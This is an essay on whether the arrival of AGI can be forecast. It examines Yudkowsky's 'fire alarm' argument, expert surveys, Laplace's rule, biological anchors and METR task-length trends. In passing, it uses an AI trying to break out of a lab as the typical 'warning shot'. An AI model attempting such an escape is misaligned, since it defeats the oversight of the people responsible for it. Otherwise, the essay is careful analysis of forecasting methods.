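# The Fire Alarm Problem: Whether the Timing of AGI Can Be Known Before It Arrives

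## The question and the 2017 essay that posed it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Published estimates of when it will arrive, which researchers call timelines, range from the next few years to the next century, and some people doubt that anyone can estimate it at all. A timeline can be a single year, but that doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so careful forecasters give a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by one date, 50% by a later date (the median) and 90% by one later still.

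The date of AGI's arrival matters most to people who have to decide when to prepare for it. AI safety research takes years, and so do laws and treaties. A foundation that expects AGI in five years should probably spend its money soon, on methods that suit today's systems. If it expects AGI in fifty, it might do better to pay for doctorates and let the rest of the endowment grow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. But Sarma and colleagues also point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same timeline and still act differently, because they weigh security risks against the gains from innovation differently.

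### One survey, two dates

The question "When will AGI arrive?" has no answer until someone defines AGI, and the wording of the definition can change the answer a great deal. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

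For the first, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the second, it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The medians are 69 years apart for what looks like nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they list some candidates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the labor question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. Some may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Others may have answered about adoption despite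 the instruction not to. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues make it too when they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment.

Nor was 2023 an odd year. The gap exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well. In the 2016 round, the basis of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave answers that averaged out to even odds of full automation in 122 years. Even with the definition held fixed, the form of the question moved the answer. Half of the 2023 respondents named years for set probabilities and half gave probabilities for set years, and the median for high-level machine intelligence came out 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. (The series has gone on since. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round under the heading "sooner than we thought".)

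Two timelines may disagree because they concern different events. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside one company, while economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

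A tighter definition helps somewhat. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts for a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave such a system an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. This is a lower bar than machines that do every task better and more cheaply, yet the dates are no earlier, though the comparison is loose because different people answered. The question's wording may also matter, because panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of them would agree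 that AGI exists, and their agreement might lag behind the technology.

### October 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the problem of agreement at the center of the subject nine years earlier, in an essay called "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the safety of AI systems that did not yet exist. MIRI announced the essay in its newsletter of 16 October 2017. In the same issue it reported a grant of $100,000 and a pledge of $55,000 from the poker company PokerStars, which gives some idea of its scale.

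When the essay appeared in 2017, the major recent event in AI was the March 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Money and people were pouring into machine learning, and ChatGPT was still five years away. Some researchers held that AGI was so distant that nobody could yet do useful work on making it safe. Yudkowsky replied that several groups had already published lists of problems to work on, but most of the essay argues against a plan he thought this position implied, which was to wait until some future event showed that AGI was close and start work then.

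Yudkowsky wrote that he could not tell how many more insights AGI would take, and he did not claim that it was close. He added that even after the next breakthrough, nobody would know how many remained, so people would probably stay about as uncertain as they were "until very near the end".

### What a fire alarm does

The title draws on the observation that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of fire. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire, and smoke from under a door is a much better sign. Yet people will sit still in a smoky room if others do, as most groups did in a well-known 1968 experiment, but get up when an alarm rings. He argues that the alarm makes it safe to react because it creates common knowledge.

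A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two night guards at a warehouse, Ruth and Omar, are each afraid of looking jumpy if they wake the owner over nothing, but would phone if sure of the other's support. On her round Ruth finds scratches on a lock, and an hour later Omar finds them too. Neither phones, because neither knows that the other has seen the scratches. Then Ruth reads Omar's note in the logbook, so she knows that he knows. Omar doesn't know that she has read it, so he still expects no support. Ruth could bring it up, but she would risk looking jumpy to Omar. Now suppose a siren goes off while they are in the same room. Each hears it, sees the other hear it, and knows that the other has seen this. They phone, even though the siren may well be weaker evidence of a burglar than the scratches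 were.

A fire alarm for AGI, in Yudkowsky's sense, would be a sign that everyone accepts as showing AGI is near. Everyone would also know that others accept it, so nobody would need to feel embarrassed about acting on it.

People often confuse a fire alarm with a warning shot, which is a harmful incident that stops short of catastrophe. In *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, the typical warning shot is an AI that tries to break out of a lab, and the typical fire alarm is an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medal counts as an alarm only if people widely agree that general human-level reasoning will follow soon after. A fire alarm need not involve any harm, and a warning shot, though evidence of danger, may not be evidence about when AGI will arrive. For example, criminals could shut down a hospital with a mediocre hacking program without AGI being any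 closer.

A private reason to worry is not an alarm either. AlphaGo gave Yudkowsky such a reason, because its methods looked to him more general than those of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He concluded that existing techniques would probably go further than he had thought. Someone else could watch the same match and conclude that Go had been easier than it looked. Yudkowsky granted that more evidence of this kind would appear, but he argued that people would always be able to dispute it.

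### Three claims in one essay

The essay runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

Yudkowsky claims that nobody can confidently predict the timing of something like AGI more than a year or two ahead. He gives five reasons, including how badly the pioneers of flight and nuclear energy judged their own progress. He makes an exception for people who see the leading project's results from the inside and share its best ideas. A forecaster who says that AGI could come tomorrow or in several decades does not contradict him, and he suspects that the best forecasters would say that. To refute him, someone would have to give a much narrower range, well in advance, and be right for good reasons.

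The essay also makes the social claim that no sign short of a running AGI will bring agreement that AGI is near. Taken literally, this is almost impossible to refute, since one dissenter is enough to keep it true. The version worth testing is that no sign will persuade enough people for someone to act on it without worrying about looking foolish. More open talk about short timelines does not refute even this version. Yudkowsky allowed that, shortly before the end, it might become respectable to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years off, and he expected prominent researchers to go on disputing it.

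His practical claim was that waiting for a sign is a mistake, because people who wait will at best act when it is "too late to help much", and on average will not act until the matter is essentially over.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Suppose the forecasting claim is right and nobody can say how far off AGI is. Governments could still sign a treaty requiring every company to halt its largest training runs for a year once some AI passes a named test. The test might be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, just as a building's fire alarm is a poor guide to whether there is a fire, but it would still work as a signal to act because everyone would know what everyone else was going to do. The social claim would then be false.

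Or suppose the forecasting claim is wrong, and one careful group has a narrow, correct timeline. The public might be unable to tell it from twenty confident timelines that are wrong. The group would then know the date without there being any agreement about it, as the social claim predicts.

The practical claim could be true even if the other two were false. If everyone knew, and agreed, that AGI would arrive in exactly thirty years, and the safety work needed forty, it would be foolish to wait. The practical claim could also be false even if the other two were true, because the methods that make AGI safe may depend on a design that nobody has invented yet. In that case, ten years of early research might achieve very little, and the money would be better saved. It is also possible to wait for a sign without waiting for others to agree about it. A foundation, for example, could choose in advance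 an observable event that would lead it to start spending, whatever others thought. The social claim is therefore a reason against waiting only for people who won't act until others do.

The practical claim therefore doesn't follow from the other two alone. It also requires that there is useful work to do now, and that people who say "later" will probably keep saying it. Yudkowsky argues for both. His evidence for the second includes MIRI's early fundraising, when people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later.

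The forecasting claim is more closely linked to the social claim, but does not prove it either. If nobody can show what a given sign implies about the date, people who disagree about it have little basis for agreeing.

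## The case that nobody can know when AGI will arrive

When Yudkowsky wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, heads of AI laboratories were publishing popular articles that put AGI decades away. He noticed that they kept giving the same three reasons. They did not know how to build AGI with the technology they had. They knew how much tedious work went into the impressive results of the day, and thought the public didn't. And they spent enough time with AI systems to see how stupid the systems still were.

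All of this may have been accurate, but Yudkowsky objects that it could have been just as accurate two years before AGI as fifty years before, so nobody can use it to predict when AGI will arrive.

### What researchers can see from where they stand

A researcher who does not see how to build something will often say that it is fifty years away. According to Yudkowsky, the researcher is expressing a feeling that stays much the same until success is very close. He cites Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who he says were pessimistic about flight and fission two or three years before they succeeded. Such estimates are sometimes right, since people also said that powered flight was decades away when it really was. But because people give the same estimate in both cases, it does not show whether a technology is decades away or only a few years away.

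Most researchers are also badly placed to tell when AGI is close. A technology arrives when the best-informed people can build it, even if the average expert cannot. Suppose a hundred teams are working on AGI and one has just found the last idea needed. The other ninety-nine could honestly say they have no idea how to build it, and a survey of all hundred would show near-unanimous doubt. To correct for this, outsiders have to allow for methods they have never heard of. Yudkowsky had not read any forecaster who did this.

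In the comments under the essay, Sarah, who worked on applications of AI and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, thought he was taking this argument too far. She agreed that a secret laboratory might already have a strong AI without her knowing, but replied that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. New papers from the top conferences disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. She would not expect that if secret research were far ahead of published research, unless the researchers were much more strategic about secrecy than she thought people were.

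She is right, and how much an outsider learns from seeing nothing depends on how likely laboratories are to leak. Suppose the outsider starts with a 10% chance that some laboratory is within two years of AGI. She thinks such a laboratory would let something slip half the time, and that no other laboratory would give the same impression. If she sees nothing, her estimate should fall to about 5%. If such a laboratory would keep its secret nine times out of ten, her estimate should fall only to about 9%. She also learns only about the next couple of years. If no project is nearly finished, AGI could still be ten years away, or sixty.

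How hard AGI looks today is also a poor guide to when it will arrive, because tools improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter to fill in the number N in a sentence: one computer science graduate can now do in a week anything that the whole research community could do with neural networks N years ago. The most common answer was five, which matched his own impression, though he didn't know the credentials of the people who replied. Frontier researchers never experience their work getting easier, because they aren't paid well to do what a student can do in a week, so they move on to whatever is hard now. If they judge AGI by how hard it would be to build with this year's tools, they will overestimate how far away it is.

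That is a good reason to distrust their estimates, but it is not a reason to give up on forecasting. A forecaster can correct for an error that always runs in the same direction. She could look at how quickly hard tasks became routine over the past ten years, for example, and shorten her estimate to match. (She would still have to guess how quickly impossible tasks become merely hard, and Yudkowsky's five years says little about that.)

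Yudkowsky argues that waiting until AI systems stop seeming stupid would not give their builders any warning either. By the time an AI impresses them with its general good sense, it may already be an AGI.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that knowing AGI is decades away requires knowing which pieces are still missing and how hard each will be to find. A builder can say that a house is six months from completion because she has built other houses and can list what remains. Nobody has built an AGI, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will be able to list what remains until the work is practically done.

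### The question that silenced a panel

Yudkowsky also suspected that most public claims that AGI was near or far were not based on any model of progress. He took the wide gap between survey answers about tasks and about occupations as one sign of this. In her comment, Sarah said she thought AGI was distant because AI systems were very weak at carrying what they learned from one problem to another, and because she thought strong AI would need new theoretical breakthroughs. But she admitted that she could not turn these reasons into a number of years, and that her answers contradicted each other when people pressed her for dates.

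Yudkowsky's main evidence is a story from a conference, where he listened to a panel of famous AI researchers. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off, and two others stayed quiet. In the question period, he asked the panel to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years.

After a silence, two panelists replied, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" is the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The panelist said that a recent system had scored in the 50s or 60s,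 and that nobody would reach 80 or 90% within two years by any technique.

Yudkowsky names neither the conference nor the two people who answered. It was probably the Future of Life Institute's meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. Yudkowsky mentions that Demis Hassabis was present, and *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Hassabis, of DeepMind, on a 7 January panel about whether and when human-level AI would come, along with Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by an attendee, says conference policy discouraged reports of who said what. If this was the meeting, the two years ended in January 2019.

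**Winograd schemas.** The prediction held, and then failed within months. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list the scores on the standard set of 273 problems:

| Date | Best new result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 63.7% | standard set |
| Early 2019 | 70.7% | standard set |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | standard set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | WNLI, a related set |
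| November 2019 | 90.1% | standard set |

People score between about 92 and 96% in most tests of this kind. The panelist's prediction held by a wide margin for the two years in question, but would have failed about five months later (ten months later on the standard set). Someone who extrapolated linearly from the scores in January 2019 would have expected a gain of a few points a year.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky thought the panelist might already be getting nervous, because a breakthrough on Winograd schemas had come within months of the panel. As an example he linked a paper with a score of 70%, probably *Cause-Effect Knowledge Acquisition and Neural Association Model* by Liu, Jiang and colleagues. The result was less of a breakthrough than it looks, because Liu and colleagues hand-picked 70 problems about cause and effect and labeled the key events in each one themselves. A related system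 from several of the same researchers scored 52.8% on the standard set, which is hardly better than guessing.

The way programs eventually beat the test supports the premise about missing pieces. Its designers had thought that a program would need common sense to do well. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them in a 2011 email that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques that solved the puzzles without understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that he was right and that high scores did not show common sense. The experts had misjudged what a program needed to resolve a pronoun, so it would be surprising if they could judge much better what AGI needs.

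The dishwasher prediction also seems to have held, but the date a robot first did the task depends on what counts as doing it. A decade before the panel, *A Vision-based System for Grasping Novel Objects in Cluttered Environments* (Saxena, Wong and colleagues, 2007) described a Stanford robot that lifted plates, bowls, mugs and wine glasses out of a dishwasher's upper tray. It picked up the object in 16 of 20 trials, so few people would trust it with their own glasses. On 27 January 2026, the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot doing the whole job (Ngo, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, 2026). According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot walked to the dishwasher, put the dishes away in cabinets across the room, then reloaded the machine and started it, taking four minutes and 61 actions with no human help. The panelist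 had also required that the robot not break any dishes, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the dishes were plastic and that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts.

The two people who answered were therefore right, as far as anyone can tell. This is very weak evidence against the idea that they had no model of progress, since each gave only one prediction and presumably chose it with care. Experts can also be badly wrong on short-range questions of this kind. The roboticist Benjie Holson set robots a graded series of challenges and expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. He told Scientific American that robots did almost all of them in the first three months.

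The silence is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky thinks the panelists had been saying what was expected of them about AGI, and that his question made them consult what they actually knew about progress, which was little. The question may also have been hard to answer. "AGI" would have been a safe answer, but he asked for the *least* impressive thing, so a good answer had to be only slightly beyond what might happen, and few people have one ready. A wrong answer would also have been embarrassing, and Yudkowsky remarks that Hassabis could have gone home and had DeepMind do whatever the panelists named.

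His inference from the silence also has a gap. He argues that anyone who can tell what will be impossible in ten years should be able to name much weaker things that will be impossible in two. But a forecaster can be sure that something will be missing without being sure what. Suppose AGI requires fifty separate abilities, and each has a 90% chance of existing within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty will exist is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who believed this would be more than 99% confident that AGI won't arrive within ten years, but she couldn't name one ability she expected to be missing.

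Her confidence depends heavily on the assumption that the fifty abilities would be achieved independently. If one general method could supply most of them together, the chance of getting all fifty might be closer to 90% than to 0.5%. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that AI researchers had no idea whether one method could do this.

### A die with twenty sides

A commenter named Scott, whom another reader described as the lead of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, gave a mathematical example in the discussion below the essay. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before she starts, she should expect to need 20 rolls. If she has rolled 30 times without success, she should still expect to need 20 more, because past rolls don't affect future ones. Just before the roll that comes up 1, she still expects to need 20 more. She knows in advance that she will be wrong in this way and can't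 avoid it, but Scott's point was that she hasn't made a mistake.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For the die it is 1 in 20, or 5%, on every roll. When the hazard rate is constant, the expected wait is one divided by the hazard rate, here 20 rolls. The median is shorter, because a few very long waits pull the average up. There is about a 10% chance of a 1 within two rolls, slightly better than even odds within fourteen, and a 90% chance within forty-five. If AGI were like this, with one roll a year, a perfect forecaster would say every New Year's Day until AGI arrived that the median was fourteen years away.

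She could still tell apart dice with 6, 20 and a thousand sides, and she would be right to prepare differently for each. So the die supports the claim that nobody can name the date, but not the claim that nobody can know anything useful about it.

With AGI, nobody knows how many sides the die has. Suppose you draw one of two dice, a 4-sided and a 20-sided, from a bag without looking, and a friend rolls it repeatedly and reports only whether a 1 has come up. At the start, the expected wait is 12 rolls and the hazard rate is 15%. After ten rolls without a 1, the odds are better than ten to one that the die has 20 sides. The expected wait has risen to between 18 and 19 more rolls, and the hazard rate has fallen below 7%. In another instance of Sarah's principle, each year without AGI gives someone who started out unsure how hard it is a reason to think it is harder.

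Not knowing when an event will come is also compatible with a hazard rate that rises over time. One commenter said that, before recent events shortened their timeline, they had spread the probability of AGI almost evenly over the next century, with 5% left for any later date. That gives each decade about a 9.5% chance. But if fifty years pass without AGI, only 52.5% of the original probability is left, so the chance for the next decade rises to about 18% (9.5 divided by 52.5). The forecasters with the die, the bag and the century would all say that they don't know when the event will come, but after a long wait they should give different odds that it will come soon.

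### How many insights are left

Yudkowsky expected the next breakthrough to leave people as uncertain as they were before, and a simple model shows when it would. Suppose AGI requires some number of insights, and researchers find them one at a time, taking exactly four years for each. If everyone's best estimate before the first insight is that AGI requires five, the expected wait is 20 years.

The expected wait for AGI depends on how sure people are of the estimate of five insights. They might believe that each insight has a 1 in 5 chance of being the last. The number of insights then has a geometric distribution, like the die's, with a mean of five. They might instead know that the number is exactly five, or think that any number from one to nine is equally likely. The table gives the expected wait just after each insight, if AGI has not yet arrived.

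| Insights found | Each has a 1 in 5 chance of being the last | Exactly five required | One to nine, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 16 years | 18 years |
| 2 | 20 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 3 | 20 years | 8 years | 14 years |
| 4 | 20 years | 4 years | 12 years |

All the forecasters start from the same average and wait the same four years for each insight, so neither number causes the difference. The conclusion that people will stay as uncertain as they are now depends on the assumption that they learn nothing about how many insights remain when they find one. Under that assumption, sixteen years of steady progress would not shorten the expected wait. But forecasters who think the number of insights has an upper limit, even a vague one like nine, should expect the wait to shrink.

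The Winograd story supports the assumption, since the designers were wrong about what their test required, and someone who can make that mistake can easily miscount what AGI requires. But the assumption is very strong if taken strictly, because it means that no discovery could ever show researchers that they were further along than they had thought. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this himself, since AlphaGo changed his view of what was left to find. His wording is also looser than the model, since he says only that it will *probably* continue to be hard to guess the number, which could be true even if the guesses improved somewhat.

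The pace of discovery also matters, and it is easier to observe than the number of insights left. If researchers began to find an insight every year instead of every four years, the expected wait in the constant column would drop from 20 years to 5. Yudkowsky accepts that people may one day be able to say that timelines are shortening, but denies that they will be able to say how long is left. In the model, they could at least say that the expected wait had fallen to about a quarter of its previous length, which would be worth knowing even if the original 20 years was a guess.

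### How far the argument reaches

Yudkowsky's exception for insiders and for forecasts a year or two ahead is hard to reconcile with another passage, where he writes that no sign short of AGI itself would let us know that AGI is ten, five or even two years away. The two passages are consistent only if "us" means the public, in which case somebody might know the date while everyone else was still deciding whether to believe it.

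Outside that exception, the argument counts against confident near dates as much as distant ones. Somebody outside the leading project who says that AGI will arrive in four years would also have to know which pieces are missing and that four years are enough to find them. Most of the essay is aimed at people who say "decades", and one commenter took it to imply that AGI might come soon. Some of its reasons do support that reading, since people who forget that tools improve, or that other teams know things they don't, will tend to predict AGI too late. But the premise about missing pieces doesn't favor early or late dates, because AGI could require one more idea or thirty. A reader who was sure that AGI was a century away should finish the essay thinking it more likely in the next ten years, and a reader who was sure it would arrive in that time should think it less likely.

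The weakest step is from "I cannot" to "nobody can". Yudkowsky acknowledges that the second is a "far stronger positive statement" than admitting his own inability. He supports it with the history of flight and nuclear energy, the premise about missing pieces, and the fact that he had never seen a forecaster write down a serious attempt to correct for the errors he describes. The last reason is an argument from absence of evidence. It gives his claim some support, since he had followed the subject for years and would probably have noticed a good attempt. But it covers only work published by October 2017, and it can't show that nobody would do better later.

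He also argues, as a fallback, that even if a few people can predict the timing, nobody else will know to listen to them rather than to the enthusiasts and the skeptics. This is much easier to defend, but it concerns whether others can recognize a good forecast. A forecaster could answer it by publishing her reasoning and a series of shorter-range predictions that others could check.

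## The case that its arrival can be forecast within useful limits

Engineers can decide how high to build a sea wall without knowing the year of the next great flood. They need only know that a flood of a certain height has, say, about a 1% chance of coming in any year. People who forecast AGI make a similar claim. Most accept that nobody can name the year, but they think they can estimate the odds, which are enough for someone choosing between a two-year project and a twenty-year one.

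Forecasters disagree with Yudkowsky about whether anyone can justify a distribution more informative than "tomorrow or in several decades". They think it can be done, mainly because many of AI's inputs, and some of its outputs, have grown at a steady rate. Sarma and colleagues name three inputs that they think are useful for prediction. The supply of computation follows from the economics of hardware. Investment reflects the judgment of people who will lose money if they are wrong. Scaling laws describe how a model's measured performance improves with the computation and data used to train it, and they have held up well so far. But none of these inputs shows what level would produce AGI, so a forecaster still needs a way to get from them to a date.

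### Seventy years without success

The simplest way to forecast AGI ignores the technology and uses only the record of past attempts. People have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field, and they have failed every year. This method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, like a roll of a die with an unknown number of sides.

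The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved a problem of this kind, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If success has the same unknown chance every year, and every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). An easy way to remember this is to add two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one without, and take the fraction of all the years that were successes.

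In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. At the start of 2020, after 64 years without success, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failure in all sixteen years to 2036 is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of success by 2036.

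Davidson rejected this answer because in 1956, when n was 0, the rule would have given even odds of AGI within a year. He replaced the starting chance of 1/2 with 1/X. In the simplest version, the chance of AGI in the next year, after n years of failure, is 1/(X + n). He chose X by considering how hard it has been to achieve similar things, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and settled on a range from 100 to 1,000. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4% if X is 300 and 9% if X is 100.

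Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because a year contains more attempts when there are more researchers. Davidson therefore tried counting growth in total research effort, which raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and growth in the computation used to train the largest systems, which raised it to 15%. He then combined the versions, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition.

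Davidson's most useful result is that the failure to build AGI since the 1950s is only weak evidence against its arriving soon. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300, 64 years without AGI lower it only to 1 in 364. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

But the method also leaves out progress short of AGI. At the start of 2026, after six more years without AGI, Laplace's rule would have lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 10/81, or 12%. Over those six years, language models went from writing shaky paragraphs to doing hours of programming, yet the rule treats each year as evidence that AGI is harder than it seemed. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to update with other kinds of evidence.

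### How much computation a mind needs

Another method is to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, and then when someone will be able to afford that much. The best-known attempt is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020.

Cotra started from an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. If training an AI took as much computation as a brain performs from birth to about the age of thirty, which is roughly a billion seconds, it would need 10^24 operations. If it took as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, it would need about 10^41. Several estimates for a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity, trained by methods like today's, fell between these two. She gave each estimate a weight and compared the result with a projection of how much computation the biggest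 spender could buy each year as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her forecast was for "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes her result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A method like this can tolerate large errors. Suppose the computation that someone can afford, allowing for better algorithms, grows tenfold every three years. A forecaster who misjudges the requirement by a factor of a thousand will be wrong about the date by nine years. But estimates of 10^24 and 10^41 differ by seventeen factors of ten, or 51 years at the same rate, so the forecast still depends heavily on how the different estimates are weighted.

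Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay made up largely of imaginary conversations. The first is set in 1988, between Yudkowsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky grants that "AGI eventually" is predictable, since brains show that the problem has a solution, but he denies that its timing can be predicted, as he had in 2017.

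He objects to forecasting from biology in particular because the computation AGI requires depends on what its builders know. The number of operations that evolution and the brain used to reach intelligence does not show how many a different route will take. He points out that Cotra's proposal would require about ten trillion times the computation of the single brain that earlier forecasters had used as their anchor. If two people can start from biology and reach estimates that far apart, most of the answer comes from something other than biology.

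Yudkowsky imagines Open Philanthropy replying that the estimate is at least a soft upper bound, because better ideas could only reduce the computation AGI requires. He answers that ignorance of how to build AGI could just as well mean it requires more. The report's actual defenders argued more carefully that Cotra was trying to bound the date by working out when enough computation would exist for known methods, and that she hadn't assumed AGI would arrive by those methods. This is a fair defense of the exercise, but the bound still depends on the assumption that known methods would work with enough computation.

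Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he was reluctant to offer his own. The closest he came was giving the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, which he did not mean entirely seriously. A later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with being right about scaling and says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Much of the error came from her assumption that algorithms would double in efficiency only every two to three years or so, when later estimates put the doubling time at well under a year. That mistake made her dates too late, but it does not settle whether Yudkowsky was right about using brains as an anchor.

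### Measuring AI by the length of the task

Forecasters can extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do instead of estimating how much computation AGI needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the most influential measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a system's time horizon. METR hires skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, comes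 from the same curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who has worked on the same code for years.

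Horizons have grown exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and growth since then has been faster. If the current horizon is h, the threshold that interests the forecaster is H, and the horizon doubles every d months, then

time to threshold = d × log2(H/h).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. If the horizon is 16 hours and the threshold is a work year of 2,000 hours, the ratio is 125, or just under seven doublings. That takes about 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 49 months if it doubles every seven.

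For much of 2026, METR's tasks could reliably measure AI capabilities only up to 16 hours of human work. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, fewer than six more doublings would bring it to a work year. That would take about 20 months at the recent pace, until the summer of 2028, or about 40 months at the older pace, until early 2030.

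### A week, a year or a career

There is no strong reason to stop at a work year. The table starts from 40 hours and shows what happens with other thresholds.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |
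| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | 39 months | 77 months |

Moving the task-length threshold from a year to a career delays the date about as much as nearly halving the speed of progress. One argument for the table's shorter thresholds is that managers split large projects into pieces that take days or weeks, so an AI that can do any month-long task might be able to do the whole project. But some of what a senior engineer knows takes years to learn and may not divide into month-long pieces, which supports the longer thresholds.

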